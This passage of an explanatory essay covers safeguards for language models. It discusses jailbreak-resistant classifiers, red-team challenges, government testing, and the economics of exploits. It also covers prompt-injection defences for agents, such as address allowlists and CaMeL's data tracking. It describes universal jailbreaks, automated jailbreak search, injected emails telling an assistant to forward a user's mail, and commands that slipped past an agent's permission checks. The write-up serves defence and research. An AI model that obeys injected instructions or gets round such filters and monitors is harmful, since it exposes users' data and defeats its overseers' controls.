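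1. A language model that has not learned to refuse requests writes many prompts for each item, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The developers add a large stock of ordinary harmless text, so that the filter learns what to leave alone.
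4. They train two classifiers on all of this. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply while the chatbot is writing it, and can cut it off partway through.

One line of the constitution can therefore cover thousands of wordings in several languages. To block something new, the developers add a line, generate fresh examples and retrain.

### The first tests

Anthropic's main target was the *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. In the first test, 183 people attacked a prototype for prizes of up to $15,000. They had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

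None of the participants' 113 reports got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Across all their reports, the most successful participant got six answers that matched the unprotected model's detail. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept showing users a little text after the classifier had flagged it.

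Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's result to estimate how much partial success helps an attacker. If making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the attacker gets detailed answers about all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker can use it for every step.

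The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, too high a rate for a commercial product. The developers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the method, gives results for about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked on a Claude model with only its usual safety training, and 4.4% worked once the classifiers were added.

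Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 4.4% is an average over prompts that a program wrote in advance, so it does not measure what people can do when they adapt to the filter. In February 2025, Anthropic therefore invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

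### The 2026 successor

The first system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and neither saw the whole conversation. Further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt.

This increased the computation the filter needed, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that uses little computation, checks every conversation and passes on only suspicious ones. In the final version, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a small calculation on numbers that the chatbot already produces while it writes. For one openly available model, they estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to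 the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier.

A probe and a separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, because the probe works from the chatbot's internal state and the classifier from the text. Together they stopped more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers did.

The table compares four versions. A serious flaw here means an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

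| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The improvement in security is less certain because the evidence for it rests on very few serious flaws. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours, people testing the final version found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as weak as the first version, they would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average. Even then, assuming the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

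The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the rate of needless refusals could be lower than these figures.

### How long experts need

Companies have an interest in reporting that their own filters work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, often by posing as an attacker. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

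Finding ways to break safeguards has become much harder in some cases. The institute tested two systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about forty times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

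Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and nothing indicates that they came from the same company. The institute calls the progress uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) contrasts five hours of work for biological requests with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

More capable models do not seem to be safer by default. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work their developers put into defences.

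### Does an update generalise?

An update that stops only the prompts people have already reported is of little use, since attackers can reword them. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng, Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether a filter can learn from a few examples to block attacks it has not seen. They took one example of each attack strategy, had a language model write many similar attacks, and retrained a prompt classifier on them. The success rate of those strategies fell by a factor of more than 240. The update also worked on attacks that differed more from the examples, but less well, reducing their success rate by a factor of more than 15.

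The Constitutional Classifiers results fit this pattern. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attacks that used kinds of rewording absent from the training data, including some entirely new jailbreaks, and the system refused over 95% of them. Training on more kinds of rewording generally improved the classifiers. But researchers had composed the held-out attacks too, and later testers found weaknesses that those attacks had not revealed.

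Anthropic's updates to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, are a more recent example. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned at the start of July with a new classifier, which blocked "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. That is a good result for a patch, but it covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

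People can disagree about whether a filter has failed. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are, because some unlock only minor misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful outputs. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

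Updates can also loosen a filter. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its rules on biology after consulting experts, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that this cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, although the filter still stops work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve harmful ends. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, so a user whose request is blocked by mistake gets a weaker answer instead of none. The first version had evidently blocked a great deal of harmless biology, which a count of jailbreaks would not have shown.

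Retraining the model may not always be necessary. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train classifiers to recognise a model's unsafe internal states and push the model away from them while it writes. Developers can train a new constraint separately and combine it with the old ones without changing the model's parameters. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the boundary the classifiers learn between safe and unsafe states matches what people mean by "unsafe". An attack that the classifiers wrongly label as safe would still get through.

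### The price of an exploit

Apostol Vassilev draws a practical recommendation from his proof about guardrails. As NIST presents it, it has three elements:

- red teams that constantly search for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them,
- continuous updates that harden the guardrails against whatever the red teams discover, and
- operational resilience, which means limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an exploit succeeds.

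The aim of retraining and updating safeguards is to make new exploits require more resources than attackers have. This aim does not require a perfect guardrail and makes sense whether or not the proof is sound.

A simple calculation shows what each element contributes. Suppose that finding an exploit costs an attacker $C$, that it works for $T$ days before the company blocks it, and that it brings in $v$ a day. The attack pays only if

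$$vT > C.$$

Red teaming raises the cost of finding an exploit ($C$) by removing the easy ones, updates shorten the time it works ($T$), and resilience lowers what it earns per day ($v$). If an exploit costs $20,000 to find and earns $1,000 a day, it has to last more than 20 days for the attacker to profit. If the company blocks it within a week, the attacker loses at least $13,000.

This works best against people who need continuing access, such as a fraud gang. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need the exploit only for an afternoon, so an update the following week would come too late. They may also care little about money. Protection against this kind of attacker depends almost entirely on $C$.

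The published tests give some idea of the size of $C$. In Anthropic's public challenge, a $20,000 prize drew one universal jailbreak within days. The seven hours of expert time in the British comparison would cost $1,400 at $200 an hour. The true cost is probably higher because people with the necessary skill are scarce, but these sums would not deter a well-funded group. They might deter a casual user, who could have used a public exploit against the earlier system within minutes.

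Attackers can also share the work of finding exploits. Once somebody publishes one, others can use it without having to find their own, until the company blocks it. NIST adds that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, others usually soon exploit the same weakness elsewhere. A company's updates may therefore come too late for its competitors unless it warns them.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with two attacks on an earlier filter. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

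### Who moves last

Like the makers of Cohen's virus detector, a filter's designers must decide how it will respond before the attacker chooses a prompt. Until they update the filter, the attacker can study it and choose prompts in response. After an update, the attacker has to start again, at least with the prompts that the update covers.

The public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week it ran, so attackers could keep adapting to a fixed defence. In normal use, the company could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the filter and retrained it after finding a weakness. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions by following them, which is slow and dangerous.

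The tests therefore give more information about how hard exploits are to find than about how long they last. A company could reduce $T$ considerably without changing the number of flaws per million attempts, and the results above would not show the reduction.

The safeguards on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are in effect a fixed rulebook. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers cannot patch such a model once other people are running it, and that users can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. In Davies's comparison, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

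A safeguard that will eventually fail can still be worth having if it delays misuse. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare, for example by strengthening other protections against the same harm.

### When attackers automate their search

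Hours of expert work are a good measure of how hard a filter is to break only while people search for jailbreaks themselves. The participants in Anthropic's paid programme found no universal jailbreak in the version with a small and a larger classifier. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that more expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Tests of the same filter could therefore give different results depending on the testers and their tools.

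In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its earlier figure of seven hours may therefore overstate the time an attacker with such a tool needs. If a program does the searching, that time depends mostly on computing power and on how many prompts the company lets it send. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final version took people 1,736 hours, but a program sending just over two prompts a second would make as many in a day.

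Defenders can also automate the search for attacks. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to invent attacks for their training data, and a company can run such a search against its own filter before releasing it. The company can test prompts without a limit on their number and see the classifier's scores, while an outsider may see only whether a request went through.

An automated search is also easier to notice than a single clever prompt if it sets off the filter thousands of times before it succeeds. A company that watches accounts as well as prompts could close the attacker's account long before the search succeeds. The attacker could spread the search over many accounts, but would have to obtain them and keep them from looking connected.

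## Safeguards that limit actions instead of judging text

Retraining improves a filter's judgement of text. A company can also limit the effects a text can have, so that fewer of the filter's judgements matter. Like the tortoise's shell, this raises $K$, the term in Ashby's law for variety that disappears without any response from the regulator.

This approach matters most for AI agents, because they read mail, web pages and documents written by strangers. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in such material, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward all the user's mail to someone else. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and Willison knew of no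 reliable way to make it obey only the user.

### Rules about actions

Amer and colleagues proved a theorem about monitors, which watch a program as it runs, to match their theorem about guards. An action is anything from a fixed list, such as a command to a device or a call to the operating system. A policy is a set of forbidden sequences of actions. Doing nothing is always permitted, and once a sequence is forbidden, every continuation of it is forbidden too. A monitor is exact if it stops a program just before its sequence of actions would become forbidden, and at no other time.

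According to the theorem, an exact monitor exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If the policy is decidable, the monitor can run the deciding algorithm before each action on everything the program has done so far plus the action it is about to take. Conversely, someone with an exact monitor can decide whether a sequence of actions is forbidden by presenting it to the monitor one action at a time. If the monitor allows every action, the sequence is permitted. If the monitor stops the sequence partway, it was already forbidden by that point, and the remaining actions cannot make it permitted.

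If the policy is undecidable, any monitor that stops every forbidden sequence must also cut short infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy that is just a list of harmful actions is decidable, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. The monitor can therefore enforce the policy exactly, as with the ban on writing to the boot sector.

As Schneider warned, this works only if the monitor detects every relevant action and can stop it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 fault in the programming agent Claude Code. Some commands got past its permission rules because the check covered only part of a compound command.

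The actions on the list also need a fixed meaning. Some agents work by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click can log in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. A list of forbidden clicks would be useless for these agents.

### A mail assistant with an address list

Suppose an assistant may read all its owner's mail but send mail only to twelve listed addresses. A sequence of actions is forbidden if it includes a message to any other address. Before each message goes out, the monitor compares the recipient's address with the list.

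An attacker's email persuades the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, but the monitor stops the message because the stranger's address is not on the list. Rewording the email doesn't change this result, because the monitor never reads the email. It only has to distinguish listed addresses from unlisted ones, however many different emails an attacker could write.

The guarantee is narrow, because the attacker could still get the assistant to send a listed colleague a false message or a file that the colleague should not see. The restriction also stops the assistant from replying to new customers. The assistant could ask the owner for approval before writing to an unlisted address, but people who get many such requests tend to stop reading them, which *APPA* (2026) calls approval fatigue.

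*The Same Zero* (2026) tested a similar list on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read while doing office, travel and banking tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent could transfer money only to six listed accounts. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of 576 runs, compared with 4.3% without the list. The agent completed 79.7% of its tasks, down from 86.6%.

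In all three successful attacks, the agent changed the user's password. The monitor enforced its policy correctly, but the policy's list covered only transfers. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which disables every tool except those the agent selects for the task in advance, stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks with the filter on.

### Two patterns for designing agents

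*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents so that, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. None of these designs is meant to produce an agent that can do every task.

The strictest pattern is the *action-selector*. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to a customer's last order or direct the customer to the password-change page. Instructions hidden in the order data cannot influence the model, because it does not read that data.

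Like any allowlist, however, the set of actions does not cover reasonable requests that the designers did not think of. The pattern also leaves much of a language model's ability unused. For example, someone who asks an assistant to find all their tax-related files wants it to look at the files and judge which are relevant.

In the less restrictive *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent lists its actions before it reads anything untrusted, and then must keep to the list. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third action or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

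Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this safeguard to make a mail and calendar assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. The loss is greater when each step depends on the result of the previous one. For example, an assistant cannot plan how to do what the boss asks in her latest email before reading it.

Permitted actions can also combine to cause harm even when the plan is fixed. If an agent plans to search for files and move them, an attacker may still be able to make it move confidential files to a public drive. A monitor could forbid this combination, but only if someone anticipated it.

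### How CaMeL tracks data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL, a system that fixes the plan in advance and also controls which data each action may use. CaMeL builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text.

Willison explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

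1. The *privileged* model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a *quarantined* model. This model can read the email but has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
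4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email that a stranger might have written, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The program may always fetch mail, but it may send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

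If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, nothing is deleted, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the model that wrote the program never receives the email. If the email instead gives a false address for Bob, the program runs as planned, and Willison's 2023 design would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL can stop this because it records that the address came from an untrusted source.

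*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes ordinary access control as a gate that either lets an agent use something or doesn't. *Information-flow control*, the older security method that CaMeL adapts, labels data and tracks it through the system. The mail assistant's address list is a gate, so it blocks every message to a new customer. Information-flow control could allow the message if the user typed the customer's address, and block it if the address came from a stranger's email.

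### What the restrictions cost

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in its first evaluation. Tests by developers of competing systems have since produced much lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of 97 tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 59 for the paper's own system.

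The checks on data seem to cause most of the loss, rather than planning in advance. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL both with and without these checks, using four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the workplace chat service Slack. They also tested their own system, ELBA, which lets an agent read data before choosing its next action. In ELBA, a part of the agent that has read untrusted data loses permission to take sensitive actions.

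Girrens and Wang (2026) made the same comparison in *SPA* for another system that plans first. The table shows the results of turning the checks on.

| System | Tested by | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Zhou and colleagues | 62–81% | 19–29% | 0% | 0% |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang | 53% | 29% | 0.4% | 0% |
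| ELBA, simulated worst case | Zhou and colleagues | 67–76% | 40–48% | 16–42% | 0% |

In Girrens and Wang's test, the checks rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed outside data to an action that required trusted data. Many ordinary tasks involve doing this. To pay an invoice, an agent has to take the account number from the invoice, which is also where a fraudster would put a false one.

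The first two rows may understate how much the checks help. Few or no attacks succeeded without them, but these were standard attacks from a benchmark, and attackers who adapt to a system usually do better. To test the worst case, shown in the third row, Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that any part of the agent that read an attacker's instructions would obey them. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without the checks, and none with them. The protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack, which is a good reason to accept the drawbacks of the checks when a mistake would be serious.

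Designers can recover some of the lost usefulness through *endorsement*, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. Each exception adds another rule that someone has to write correctly. For example, a company could let its agent use an account number from an invoice if it matches the supplier's record.

Planning first has its own drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, points out that the planner has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before seeing any results. Its developers had to add these formats to the tools' descriptions.

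Planning is much harder for agents that use a screen, because the plan has to cover pop-ups, missing windows and failed clicks that the planner never sees. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents, the plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance with five attempts at each task, and 28% with one attempt.

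An attacker could not add new actions to these plans, but could still steer the agent into the wrong branch by misleading the model that read the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that cross-checked that model's output, and attacks succeeded against both.

### Who writes the policy

The theorem about monitors takes the set of forbidden sequences as given, but in practice somebody has to write it and keep it up to date. CaMeL has a separate policy for each tool. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he still finds them hard after two decades of working on application security.

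A policy can also require distinctions that the monitor cannot make. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026), which cites Ashby on requisite variety, studies software that sits between a model and its tools. The software receives the model's proposed action and some information about the situation, then chooses a response. The paper proves that a safe rule based only on the software's current input exists if and only if, for every group of situations that produce the same input, at least one response is safe in all of them.

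For the mail assistant, refusing to send a message is nearly always safe, so a safe rule is easy to find. But an assistant that always refused would never finish a task, so Zhong and Zhu require a separate proof that the system makes progress.

### Harm through words

When a chatbot explains how to build a weapon, its only action is sending a reply. A monitor can stop the reply, but deciding whether to stop it requires judging the text.

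Amer and colleagues show that a monitor has the same limit as a guard if it must judge the actions that write and deliver text. If a policy forbids delivering certain texts, the sequence of actions that writes and delivers a text is forbidden exactly when the text is. An algorithm that could judge every sequence could therefore judge every text, so if the policy on texts is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. Even when the policy is decidable, limiting a chatbot's tools does not restrict what it writes, so its developer still needs a classifier that judges text.

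Agents can also do harm through words. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect an agent's final output to its user. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document, the agent's summary might repeat it, and the user might follow it.

A monitor can still help if the harm requires a later action that it can observe and stop. If a misleading summary persuades an employee to pay a fraudster, the company's payment system can refuse to send money to an account that is not on its list of suppliers. This safeguard does not work when someone follows weapon instructions at home, because there is no similar system to block their actions.
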